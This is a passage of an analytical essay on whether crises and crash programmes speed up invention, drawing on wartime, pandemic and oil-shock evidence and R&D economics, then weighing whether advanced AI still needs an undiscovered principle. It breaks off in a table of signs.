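Most of the new trials tested existing drugs, and most of those failed. Existing drugs were a sensible place to start because doctors knew they were reasonably safe and factories could already make them. The trials were a directed search, like OSRD's malaria programme.

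Companies also changed what they patented. Clancy reports that Bloom and colleagues (2021) searched US patent applications for terms such as "telework" and "video chat" and found an abrupt rise in the share related to remote work. This is good evidence that invention changed direction but weak evidence of new ideas, because an application filed a few months after an emergency begins probably combines or adapts things that already existed. Some applicants may also have added a few words about working from home to inventions they were going to patent anyway.

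Researchers' work can suffer when they change direction, even if plenty of them are willing to do so. *The pivot penalty in research*, published in Nature in 2025, uses millions of papers and patents to measure how far researchers moved from their earlier work. The further they moved, the less impact their new work tended to have, and this was also true of Covid-19 research. The paper measures scientific impact mainly by citations, which may be a poor guide to usefulness in an emergency. A hospital can benefit from a quick, competent study even if nobody cites it five years later.

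If the pattern holds, a crisis agency should usually look for people whose skills are already close to the problem. Edwin Cohn, for example, had spent years on protein chemistry before his wartime work on blood.

### Energy technology after the oil shocks

The oil shocks of the 1970s show how technology can change over a much longer period. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) estimated how efficiently the US economy turned energy into output. As Clancy explains, their model has separate technologies for labour and energy. If energy technology doubles, one barrel of oil produces as much as two did before.

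Nobody can observe energy technology directly, but economists can calculate it if they assume that firms use labour and energy efficiently. In a standard model of this type:

energy technology = (output ÷ energy used) × (energy's share of GDP ÷ a constant)^(ε ÷ (ε − 1))

Here ε measures how easily firms can replace energy with labour. Hassler and colleagues assume that this is quite hard, so ε is small, the exponent is close to zero, and the estimate is almost the same as output per unit of energy. If ε were 0.5 instead, the exponent would be −1, and doubling energy's share of GDP would halve the estimate.

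They estimate that energy technology stagnated before the oil shocks and improved steadily afterwards. A barrel of oil in 2020 did the work of about three in 1950. If nearly all of the improvement came after 1973, the rate was a little over 2% a year. The improvement continued long after oil prices had fallen, though it was so gradual that it is hard to call it a sudden burst of invention.

The crisis therefore seems to have changed the direction of technology for decades, but it is less clear that the crisis increased total progress. Labour technology tended to improve more slowly when energy technology improved faster, as we would expect if engineers had moved from one to the other. Clancy warns against making too much of this, because the comparison uses only three data points.

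The estimates may also reflect changes other than inventions. An economy can get more output from a barrel of oil because somebody designs a better engine or because steelworks close and insurance offices open. A model with one figure for the whole economy can't separate the two.

### Aircraft plants short of workers and machines

In 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft, and the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets believed the United States lacked the capacity to build them. American factories later built 100,000 in a single year. Ilzetzki (2022), another study that Clancy summarises, examines how they did it.

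At first, aircraft manufacturers added workers and machines. After 1943 the growth in both slowed or stopped, but output, measured by aircraft weight, kept rising. Records for individual manufacturers show that, on average, they became more productive when they received more orders. The effect was greatest for those already closest to full capacity, which had the least room to hire people or add machines.

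Bomber factories running at full capacity improved more than those with the same orders but spare capacity, which suggests that pressure made managers look for better methods. Practice alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because workers get faster the more bombers they build, and that should have helped both groups about equally.

Aircraft manufacturers under pressure were more likely to switch from building aircraft individually to using production lines, to buy more parts from outside firms, and to change how they managed workers so that fewer quit. They mostly found these methods in other industries, so the methods were not new to American industry, although they were new to many of the people making aircraft.

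Ilzetzki's results seem to conflict with Field's finding that productivity in American manufacturing fell during the war. Both could be right, since aircraft makers had enormous orders for similar products, while Field's figures cover all of manufacturing. His main comparison is also with 1948, after most bomber production had ended. Measuring aircraft output by weight avoids Field's problem of deciding what a bomber was really worth, but a heavier aircraft isn't necessarily a better one.

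### Effort, direction and new principles

The evidence that crises change the direction of research is strong because the data on trials, patents and energy use agree, despite having different weaknesses. The evidence that crises increase total research effort is good for Covid-19 trials but weaker for the oil shocks. The data on novelty mostly support Conant and Clancy, since doctors tested old drugs, aircraft makers borrowed methods, and the Polaris engineers avoided new technology when they were in a hurry.

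None of these studies directly counts new principles. Hindsight and TRACES come closest, but they label research "undirected" based on the researcher's motive. Tu Youyou's work on artemisinin would count as directed research, even though she found something no scientist had known, while plenty of curiosity-driven research only refines what researchers in the field already believe.

Productivity figures are even less useful for distinguishing invention from deployment. A factory's output per worker can rise by 10% because a physicist discovered a new effect or because a foreman moved the workbenches closer together, and the figures will look the same. The postwar growth of patents in OSRD's fields and the fall in scientific papers after 1914 have a similar limitation.

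Specialists could count new principles only by judging whether each technology in a large sample depended on something nobody knew when the crisis began. They would often disagree, as physicists still do about the Frisch-Peierls estimate.

### Failed projects and forgotten crises

Studying only successes can give a misleading answer even if every case is accurate. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged that Hindsight had left out failures, partly because failure is hard to define. The Navaho missile, for example, never entered service but produced a great deal of useful technology.

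Suppose a historian finds 32 successful crisis projects, and 30 of them relied on principles that scientists already knew. This seems to show that crises are bad at finding missing principles. But it depends on how many projects of each kind people started, as these two invented cases show:

| | Known principle: started | Known principle: succeeded | Missing principle: started | Missing principle: succeeded |
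|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 50 | 30 | 50 | 2 |
| Case B | 50 | 30 | 4 | 2 |

In case A, projects with a missing principle succeed only 4% of the time. In case B, they succeed half the time, almost as often as other projects, but hardly anybody tries them. A historian who sees only the successes can't tell the two cases apart.

The Second World War may have been closer to case B in that people started few such projects. Gross and Sampat quote Conant as writing that during the war further advances in pure science "for the most part were suspended". But the success rate might not have been as high as in case B. The failures to develop synthetic penicillin and an HIV vaccine are reasons to think it would have been much lower, though a few prominent failures are not a representative sample.

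The evidence also depends on which crises people choose to study. Clancy picked the pandemic, the oil shocks and the Second World War because they illustrate how need can lead to innovation. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, which made it at least as urgent as Covid-19. Many researchers at the time blamed a bacterium, and nobody isolated a human influenza virus until 1933. Including it would make crises seem less likely to produce inventions and would support Clancy's argument that need is not enough without knowledge.

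## Why money and urgency shorten some research more than other research

A bigger budget speeds up some projects much more than others. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, lists three ways to finish sooner by spending more: starting later stages before the earlier ones are complete, trying several approaches at once, and putting more people on the same task. All three work best when specialists already know roughly what to do.

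### Building the factory before the design is finished

A company normally pays for a factory only after the design has passed its tests. In a crisis, testing and construction can overlap, as they did when the Manhattan Project skipped its pilot plants and when Operation Warp Speed paid for vaccine factories during the trials. The risk is that the design fails and the factory is useless.

Suppose a factory costs $100 million and building it early saves 20 months. If the design has a chance *f* of failing, the expected waste is *f* × $100 million and the expected saving is (1 − *f*) × 20 months, so:

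expected waste per month saved = $5 million × f ÷ (1 − f)

Each month saved by overlapping costs about $560,000 if the chance of failure is 10%, $5 million if it is 50%, and $45 million if it is 90%. Overlapping is impossible if nobody has a design. For example, nobody could have built a plant for synthetic penicillin in 1943, because chemists didn't know which reactions the plant would have to carry out.

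Gross and Sampat argue that governments should lean towards spending too much in a crisis, because spending too little is likely to cost far more. But they also say that governments can't use existing economic models to determine when to build factories at risk, or how many.

There is little evidence on what hurrying costs. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971), in *The Anatomy of the Product-Innovation Process*, wrote that economists had little or no information on the question outside a few areas. They collected data on 29 product innovations, and in *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision* (1971) they examined how far companies had overlapped the stages of development and how quickly companies should have worked to make the most profit. The answers depend partly on managers' estimates, which are hard to avoid because a company develops a product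 only once and never sees what a faster schedule would have cost.

Teece (2008) studied 20 projects in which companies set up factories abroad using American technology. He measured the elasticity of cost with respect to time, which is roughly the percentage by which costs rise when a project takes 1% less time. This elasticity was higher when nobody had used the technology commercially before. That is consistent with hurrying being harder with new technology, but the sample is small, and even the newest of these technologies was ready for use in a factory.

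*The Speed and Cost of Industrial Innovation*, a study of about 200 Japanese and American firms, supports the same conclusion. The Japanese firms innovated much faster and more cheaply than the American firms when they used technology from outside the firm, but had no apparent advantage when they developed the technology themselves. The study compares two countries in ordinary times, so it is only indirect evidence about crises.

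Scherer recalls that General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted that the quickest way to develop something was also the cheapest. Speeding up a very slow project can save money, because the project doesn't have to pay for its staff and buildings for as long.

### Trying several approaches at once

If *N* independent approaches each have a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, as with the malaria drugs. Here each approach might be a whole factory or weapon design. With *p* = 0.2, the chance of at least one success is 67% with five approaches and 89% with ten.

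Trying ten approaches one after another gives the same 89% chance of eventual success and costs less on average, because the work can stop as soon as one succeeds. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, showed that the cost rises faster and faster as the schedule gets shorter. The table applies his model to the ten approaches, assuming each takes one year and costs $1 million.

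| Approaches tried at a time | Average time (years) | Average cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

Saving the first two years cost only half a million dollars, while saving the last four months cost over $3 million. Whether those last months are worth the money depends on how much a solution is worth each year, so a government at war should pursue more approaches at once than a university in peacetime.

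Another, less obvious drawback of trying everything at once is that teams can't learn from a failed attempt before starting the next one.

In 1961 the economist Richard Nelson gave an example in which the Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Flight tests have a 40% chance of showing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months.

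With one prototype, the aircraft takes 58 months and costs $90 million on average. With two, it takes 51 months and costs $88 million, because the second prototype makes it less likely that the Air Force will end up with a poor design. So the faster plan is also cheaper here, as Schriever claimed. But Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one after another. Building up to three this way, and stopping at the first good design, costs about $80 million but takes 66 months.

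Five prototypes would cut the average time to 42 months for $104 million. No number of prototypes could get it below 40 months, because even a good design needs 20 months of testing and 20 months of further development.

*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) is an earlier memorandum for RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force. It recommends trying several approaches in parallel most strongly when the advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. The atomic bomb met the first two conditions but not the third. Scherer reports that in May 1942 officials expected each of the five methods of making bomb material to cost about $100 million. The government paid for them anyway because it was so afraid of being late.

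### When every path lacks the same idea

The formula for parallel paths overstates the chance of success if the approaches tend to fail together. Scherer warned in 1966 that an organisation running several approaches tends to keep them close to the ideas its leading scientists prefer. Using rival organisations helps, but their scientists have mostly read the same journals. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* notes that many possible strategies for attacking a scientific problem are public knowledge.

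Suppose there is a 50% chance that every path lacks the same missing idea, in which case they all fail. If the idea isn't missing, each path has a 20% chance as before. Then:

chance of at least one success = 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^N)

Ten paths now give 45% and twenty give 49%. No number of paths gives more than 50%.

A manager planning a programme could easily make the mistake of treating these paths as independent. Ten independent paths with a 10% chance of success each would give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, so the manager would be much too optimistic even if the 10% estimate for each path was exactly right.

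Each failure also makes it more likely that the idea is missing. If all ten paths fail, the chance that they all depend on the same missing idea rises from 50% to about 90%, and an eleventh path of the same kind has only a 2% chance of working. Funding a different kind of approach then makes more sense. Funders of HIV vaccines may have been in roughly this position after repeated failures, though nobody could have calculated the odds.

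### Adding people to the same problem

Doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles the rate of progress. Economists often represent this with an equation that the growth economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, and which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write as:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here *A* is the level of technology, *I* is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder progress gets as technology advances. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment. Doubling the effort multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, so the rate doubles if λ is 1 and rises by less if λ is below 1. Economists call these diminishing returns "stepping on toes".

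Researchers lose time by duplicating each other's work, keeping each other informed and waiting for each other's results. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) compares this with Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster computers can finish a task by sharing it. If a quarter of the work must be done in sequence, adding workers can make the job at most four times as fast.

The table shows how much λ matters if salaries are the only cost and the problem doesn't get harder along the way.

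| λ | Speed with ten times the staff | Staff needed to halve the time | Total cost of halving the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 times as fast | 32 times as many | 16 times as much |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as fast | 4 times as many | twice as much |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times as fast | 2.5 times as many | 1.3 times as much |

Published estimates cover this whole range. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined many earlier studies and found an average of about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher when studies measured effort by labour, and lower when they included only rich countries. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates from 0.10 to 0.85, several based on patents. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75.

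The number of researchers and the level of technology have both risen for decades, so when progress per researcher falls, it is hard to tell whether the field has become crowded or the remaining ideas have become harder to find.

Erdil and colleagues are more pessimistic about the data. They say researchers often can't even rule out a λ of zero, which would mean measured effort made no difference. I take this as a sign of poor measurement rather than evidence that research is useless. For example, a study might count the researchers in one field and miss useful work in a neighbouring one.

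The equation also describes smooth progress, which can hide the sudden advances this dispute is about. Erdil and colleagues plot the efficiency of Stockfish, a chess program that programmers improved frequently between 2013 and 2024. Its efficiency rose gradually for years, then jumped in 2020, when the programmers added neural-network methods. A single λ for the whole period would average that jump with the smaller improvements.

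None of these estimates comes from a crash programme, so using them to predict the effect of a government suddenly hiring ten times as many physicists requires assuming that λ stays the same far outside the range of the data.

### Can more money buy the missing idea?

A reasonable objection is that more people with more equipment are more likely to think of a missing idea. If so, money can buy discoveries, though more slowly than it can buy a factory.

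The 50% limit above assumes that nobody looks for the missing idea. Suppose the government also funds an exploratory group that, if the idea is missing, has a 10% chance of finding it each year. Over four years, the group would have a 34% chance of finding it. If the idea could be used on the ten paths as soon as the group found it, the overall chance of success would rise from 45% to about 60%. In a real crisis the gain would be smaller, because there would be no time to use an idea found in the fourth year.

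The evidence for this objection is weak. In *The Economics of Invention*, a survey of the literature, Nelson (1959) concludes that the prospect of profit strongly motivates invention, but that technological advance is extremely difficult to predict or plan. Most estimates of λ are above zero, so more research effort does seem to produce more output. But the studies measure output by patents or productivity, which mostly reflect improvements to existing technology.

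The evidence from individual cases is mixed, since China's military malaria project found artemisinin but the US Army's much larger screening programme found nothing as new. We can't estimate the price of a discovery from two cases, and both projects were searches that followed a familiar procedure. I think the objection is right in principle, but nobody knows whether ten times the money would bring forward the discovery of a new scientific principle by one year or by twenty.

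The quality of researchers may matter more than their number. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the possibility that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers could not replace one genius. A government can hire thousands of competent chemists, but it can't produce more people like Szilard on demand, and it may not recognise the ones it has.

### Why exact needs and quick tests help

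Research is much easier to hurry when people can say exactly what they need and find out quickly whether they have it. A quick test allows more attempts before the deadline. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of working. A team that can make and test one attempt a week has a 65% chance of success within two years, but a team that needs a year for each attempt has only a 2% chance. The first team can also learn from many more failures.

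Parallel paths also depend on tests. In Nelson's example, the second prototype saves time only because flight tests show which design is better. If the tests were useless, the Air Force would have to choose at random. The aircraft would still take 58 months on average, and the second prototype would add $10 million to the cost. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* therefore recommends parallel work when the early stages can remove much of the uncertainty.

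People can work separately without constant supervision when they know exactly what is needed, as Randall and Boot did when Oliphant demanded one kilowatt at a wavelength of ten centimetres. OSRD used a similar arrangement on a large scale. Gross and Sampat explain that its contracts bought research services rather than a particular product, while the military supplied the problems. OSRD also sent scientists to the battlefield to see those problems firsthand. A soldier may know that a radar set has to work in freezing weather, which a physicist in a laboratory could easily overlook.

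Some tests are slow however urgent the need is. A vaccine trial can't finish until people catch the disease, and a drug's long-term side effects take years to appear. A quick test can also give the wrong answer, as when German chemists rejected chloroquine.

People looking for a missing principle often can't say what a successful result would look like. Fermi's group, for example, missed fission partly because they had no reason to look for large fragments of uranium.

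## Whether advanced AI still needs conceptual breakthroughs

In 2020, Levin and Maas thought that human-level AI (AGI) most likely needed more basic research first. AI systems have improved enormously since then, but as of late 2026 researchers still disagree about whether AGI requires a principle that hasn't been discovered yet.

The argument is mostly about large language models, neural networks trained to predict the next token (roughly a word) in a text. Developers have improved them largely by scaling, or adding computing power and data to known methods.

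In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But respondents could have given this answer whether they expected AGI to need a few modest changes or a revolution. The survey also came before most of the progress described below.

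### What the doubters think is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and used to be Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks AI's main gap is understanding the physical world. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that he told a conference in Seoul that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions. He accepts that they are good at coding and mathematics but says they fall short in robots and self-driving cars. According to *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026), he expects the next breakthrough to come from systems that can understand, predict and act in the physical world.

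LeCun supports this with a calculation, which the Chinese news site ITHome reported in *Yann LeCun: AI trained only on text can never reach human-level intelligence*. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, receiving about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve. So:

text = 20 to 30 trillion × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes

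vision = 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A small child has seen about as much raw data as the model has read. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The calculation is weaker than it looks because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, so a byte of it usually carries much less information than a byte of text. Children born blind also grow up intelligent without visual data. If the problem were only a shortage of such data, companies could train on more video. LeCun's more important claim is that they need a different method. His company, AMI Labs, is developing one that predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of every detail.

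Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, is more worried about generalisation. *Nvidia invests billions in Ilya Sutskever's AI company SSI* (Yu, 2026) reports that he thinks returns from scaling are diminishing and that current models can excel at one task but fail when the setting changes. In July 2026, when Nvidia invested in his company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), he said it had research worth scaling up. He evidently thinks he has at least part of the answer, but SSI keeps its research secret, so outsiders can't judge it.

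The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long complained that language models are unreliable. He expects AGI to combine deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) with something else, and has often suggested explicit rules and symbols. In September 2026, the Spanish newspaper *Expansión* reported that he disputed the description of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, as AGI.

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, holds a different position from these doubters, though he is often grouped with them. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel asked him in October 2025 why AI agents could not yet do an employee's job. Karpathy said they were not intelligent enough, could not use computers well and did not learn continually from experience. He thought fixing these problems would take about a decade, but he called them "tractable". He mostly predicted hard work,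 though he also expected more upheavals like the two or three that had already changed the field.

A year later, in October 2026, Karpathy sounded much more impressed. According to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, he said that advanced AI could do in weeks some technical work that would have taken highly experienced people years, but that most professionals still saw only a modest benefit. By then he worked for Anthropic, where, Fortune (2026) reports, his job was to use its Claude models to speed up research on training.

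### Why others expect known methods to be enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, made one of the most explicit arguments for scaling in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms added a similar gain. Together, these were equivalent to increasing computing power about tenfold each year, or 10,000-fold over four years. He also expected developers to remove obvious handicaps, such as making a model answer a hard question without first working through it. He concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible".

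Aschenbrenner's forecast therefore includes a steady supply of new techniques. He could be right even if bigger computers alone would not be enough.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has believed in scaling for years. He has said that he and his co-founders left OpenAI after developing strong convictions about scaling, according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*. Anthropic now discusses the possibility that AI systems could build their own successors.

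OpenAI's position is less explicit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from late 2026, the company says it must continue building smarter AI and plans for superintelligence, but it doesn't argue that known methods will get there. It does call perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual tokens)

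A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely tokens. Scaling has reduced perplexity quite predictably. Perplexity makes most sense as a measure of intelligence if better prediction leads to the other abilities people want, which LeCun disputes.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever all have a stake in whether advanced AI still needs conceptual breakthroughs. The two companies raise money to scale their models, while LeCun and Sutskever raise it to look for other approaches.

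Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* takes a different approach. It accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, and argues that the wait could still be short. Its estimate uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more. In its usual form:

chance of a new paradigm within x years = x ÷ (x + t)

The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so *t* is 9. This gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years.

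The formula uses only one date, so it provides little information. In the post's list of landmarks, 43 years separate the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 from modern deep learning. Someone using the formula in 1976 would have estimated a 25% chance of a new paradigm within three years, but the next one on the list came 34 years later. The list also leaves out the work of the 1980s on training networks with several layers, so the gaps depend on what the author counts as a landmark. The next paradigm also might not be the one AGI needs.

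Astral Codex Ten also argues that companies will not pursue new paradigms while scaling works. If scaling stops working, it predicts, they will spend a few confusing months testing proposals they "already have lying around", and progress will resume. This assumes that one of the proposals is right. In 1943 chemists had plenty of ideas for making penicillin, but none closed its ring efficiently.

Some investors haven't waited for scaling to fail before funding other approaches. In *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, Singh cites The Economist's estimate that 29 new research laboratories, including SSI, raised $23 billion in two years. Not all of them are looking for a new paradigm, but people with unusual ideas about AI can clearly raise money.

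### Reasoning models: a new idea or engineering?

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length. The company reported that o1 solved 74% of problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o.

The basic method is fairly simple:

1. Developers start with a language model that has already learned from a great deal of text.
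2. They give it problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics questions or programs that have to pass a test.
3. The model writes many attempts at each problem, including its working.
4. The developers adjust the model so that the kinds of working that led to correct answers become more likely.
5. When people use the model, it writes out its working before answering, and it usually does better on hard problems if it has more time.

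The essential ideas are older than o1. Researchers have trained neural networks to repeat rewarded choices since at least the early 1990s. In January 2022, researchers at Google showed that large models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps. Two months later, researchers at Stanford and Google published a method for training a model on the steps it had written when they led to a correct answer. OpenAI still had to make this work reliably at scale, but nobody had to discover a new principle after 2022.

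The method needed a good language model to start from. Karpathy told Patel that much earlier, at OpenAI, he had worked on an agent trained to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys more or less at random and rarely earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. In 64 attempts, it has a 96% chance of solving it at least once, and the developers can reinforce that success. If the chance per attempt were one in a billion, all 64 would almost certainly fail.

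Reasoning models are therefore most like the cavity magnetron, an important invention that combined known ideas. Astral Codex Ten lists them as a landmark discovery, which is also reasonable, since scaling the old method alone might have taken much longer to get the same results. A doubter who said in 2023 that language models needed something new to reason well would have been right, and so would an optimist who said they needed no new principle.

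### Sorting the gaps

Some abilities that AI still lacks may need only a directed search, like the one for malaria drugs, while others may depend on a principle that hasn't been discovered. A third possibility is that the current method works and improves with more resources, but nobody knows how much is enough, just as it was unclear in 1940 how much uranium a bomb would need.

| Missing ability | Most likely kind of gap |
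|---|---|
| Reliability on long tasks | Unknown quantity |
| Using computers and images | Unknown quantity |
| Predicting the physical world | Directed search, or a missing principle if LeCun is right |
| Learning continually from experience | Directed search, possibly a missing principle |
| Learning from few examples | Possibly a missing principle |

These classifications are guesses, and specialists would disagree about most of them.

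Reliability is hard because errors accumulate. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. At 99.9% the chance is 90%. Developers know several ways to reduce errors, including more training and having the system check its own work, but they don't know whether these will reduce errors enough at an affordable cost.

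Continual learning is more contested. Developers normally stop adjusting a model before they release it. The model can use whatever a customer tells it during a task, but this doesn't change the network. According to Patel, training Meta's Llama 3 stored about 0.07 bits in the network per token of training data, while the model's temporary working memory takes about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared what a model learned in training to a "hazy recollection" of something read a year ago. Employees somehow turn each day's detailed memories into lasting skills, which current models don't do on the job.

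Developers could attempt continual learning by continuing to train each customer's copy of a model. One reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that the obstacle is mostly economic, because every company would need its own copy and would have to start again when a better model came out. Another pointed out that an agent that learns 100 times more slowly than a person would need to be shown a task 500 to 1,000 times. If that is the real problem, continual learning depends on learning from few examples, and making copies cheaper won't solve the problem.

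Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that developers can turn a language model into a true continual learner. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects superintelligence to come from a very different paradigm that works more like the brain. This is one of the clearest claims that AI is still missing a principle.

Learning from few examples is the best candidate for a missing principle. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 450,000 years to read 20 trillion words. People learn to write and reason from a tiny fraction of that. The comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage, because evolution gave them brains that were already good at learning, but the difference is still enormous.

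Models also struggle in sciences where data are scarce. At a Seoul forum covered in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Scientists weigh what AI really knows at Daesung science forum*, the mathematician Kim Jae-kyoung described a study in which researchers tried to predict the effect of changing two genes at once. Adding up the known effects of changing each gene gave better predictions than five well-known AI models did.

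Unlike the designers of an HIV vaccine, AI researchers know that a solution exists, because human brains learn this way. But researchers don't know how brains do it, or whether a machine needs to do it the same way.

### How earlier claims fared

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, designs tests that are easy for people but hard for AI systems. In its ARC-AGI-2 test, a system gets a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games, all solvable by people, in which the player has to discover the goal and the rules without instructions.

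| Test | Date | Best AI score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | about 4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | 95% (OpenAI's own figure) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7% |

GPT-6 Astra achieved both September scores. Language models can work out unfamiliar rules from a few examples, at least in puzzles like these, so anyone who ruled that out in early 2025 was wrong. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

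Something similar has happened in mathematics. TechRadar's *An unreleased AI tackled a 150-year-old math problem* reports that a mathematician at Anthropic believes he has proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the field's most famous open problems, with the help of an unreleased version of Claude. Other mathematicians haven't yet accepted the proof. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues, in a paper that ITHome describes, that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius. That view will be harder to defend if mathematicians accept the proof.

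The optimists have made mistakes too. Karpathy told Patel that around 2013 AI researchers began training agents on Atari games, and that for several years much of the field, including OpenAI, treated games as a route to general intelligence. He now calls this a misstep and says people repeatedly tried to build complete agents before they had the necessary components.

### Why test scores can't settle it

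GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the software around the model. It scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with features that OpenAI had designed to manage its working memory. This suggests that much of the remaining difficulty was an engineering problem. The result doesn't show that the model could retain useful information for a month.

AI systems also tend to score well first in subjects where a computer can check the answer, because developers can train reasoning models most easily in those subjects. Former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner calls AI's abilities "spiky" in NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. He thinks AI systems are already superintelligent in many areas of mathematics but still lack some common sense. Even if an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, the proof would therefore be weak evidence that it could run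 a school.

Some tests do not measure the disputed abilities. Researchers normally measure perplexity, for example, on a fixed model, so it can keep improving from one model to the next even if none of them learns anything after its release.

A more useful experiment would keep the method the same, increase only the computing power, and test kinds of task that the developers had not trained for. Suppose the error rate starts at 20% and halves each time computing power rises tenfold. Reaching 1% would take about 20,000 times as much computing power, an amount that would then be known but might be unaffordable. If the error rate instead stopped falling at 10%, developers would need to find a better method.

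Another test is whether AI can do ordinary jobs. Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that companies use AI so little outside coding because it lacks necessary abilities, rather than because new technology always spreads slowly. He cites Byrnes's observation that skilled immigrants join the economy immediately. Both overstate how quickly this happens, since immigrants often need licences and time to learn a new system, but the comparison suggests a good trial. A company could give an AI system a job for six months, with the same instructions and corrections as a new employee, and not let the developer retrain it.

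If a system built with today's methods did as well as the employee across many kinds of work, the claim that AGI needs an undiscovered principle would be very hard to defend. A failure would be less informative, because the developers could reasonably say they needed more computing power or another year.

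## What a crisis effort could speed up in AI

A government that wanted AGI quickly would have to decide how much to spend before researchers had settled whether it required a principle not yet discovered. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), Martin and Halina, two philosophers and historians of science, argued that a crash programme for AI would be a much riskier investment than the bomb had been. The investment in the Manhattan Project succeeded, they argued, because the project "proceeded from well-understood principles". Nobody knew the principles behind intelligence, in machines or in animals.

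Their other four differences concern the goal, the people, the money and the motive. A bomb either explodes or it doesn't, but experts don't agree on how to recognise AGI. Many of the best nuclear physicists had fled from Europe to the United States, where the wartime government could put nearly all of them to work on one task. AI researchers work for competing companies. The bomb cost $2 billion, or about $30 billion in 2019 money, and no government's AI strategy came close to that. Fear of a German bomb also gave the work an urgency that AI research lacked.

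The point about principles fits the history of the bomb quite well, apart from the surprise about plutonium in 1944. But engineers don't always need to understand a thing to build it. Randall and Boot made their magnetron when nobody fully understood magnetrons, and factories were making penicillin in tanks before chemists had agreed on its structure. AI developers have improved language models enormously without a good theory of why they work. Not knowing how intelligence works is therefore weaker evidence that a crash programme would fail than not knowing what to do next.

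### How to tell when a crash programme would work

Levin and Maas cite Martin and Halina but point out that the differences might not last. They suggest six signs that a Manhattan-style effort could achieve AGI. The last column of the table is a rough judgement of where AI stands in late 2026.

| Sign | What it means | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped sub-problems | Solving a known list of problems would add up to AGI | Weak: researchers can list gaps but disagree about whether the list is complete |
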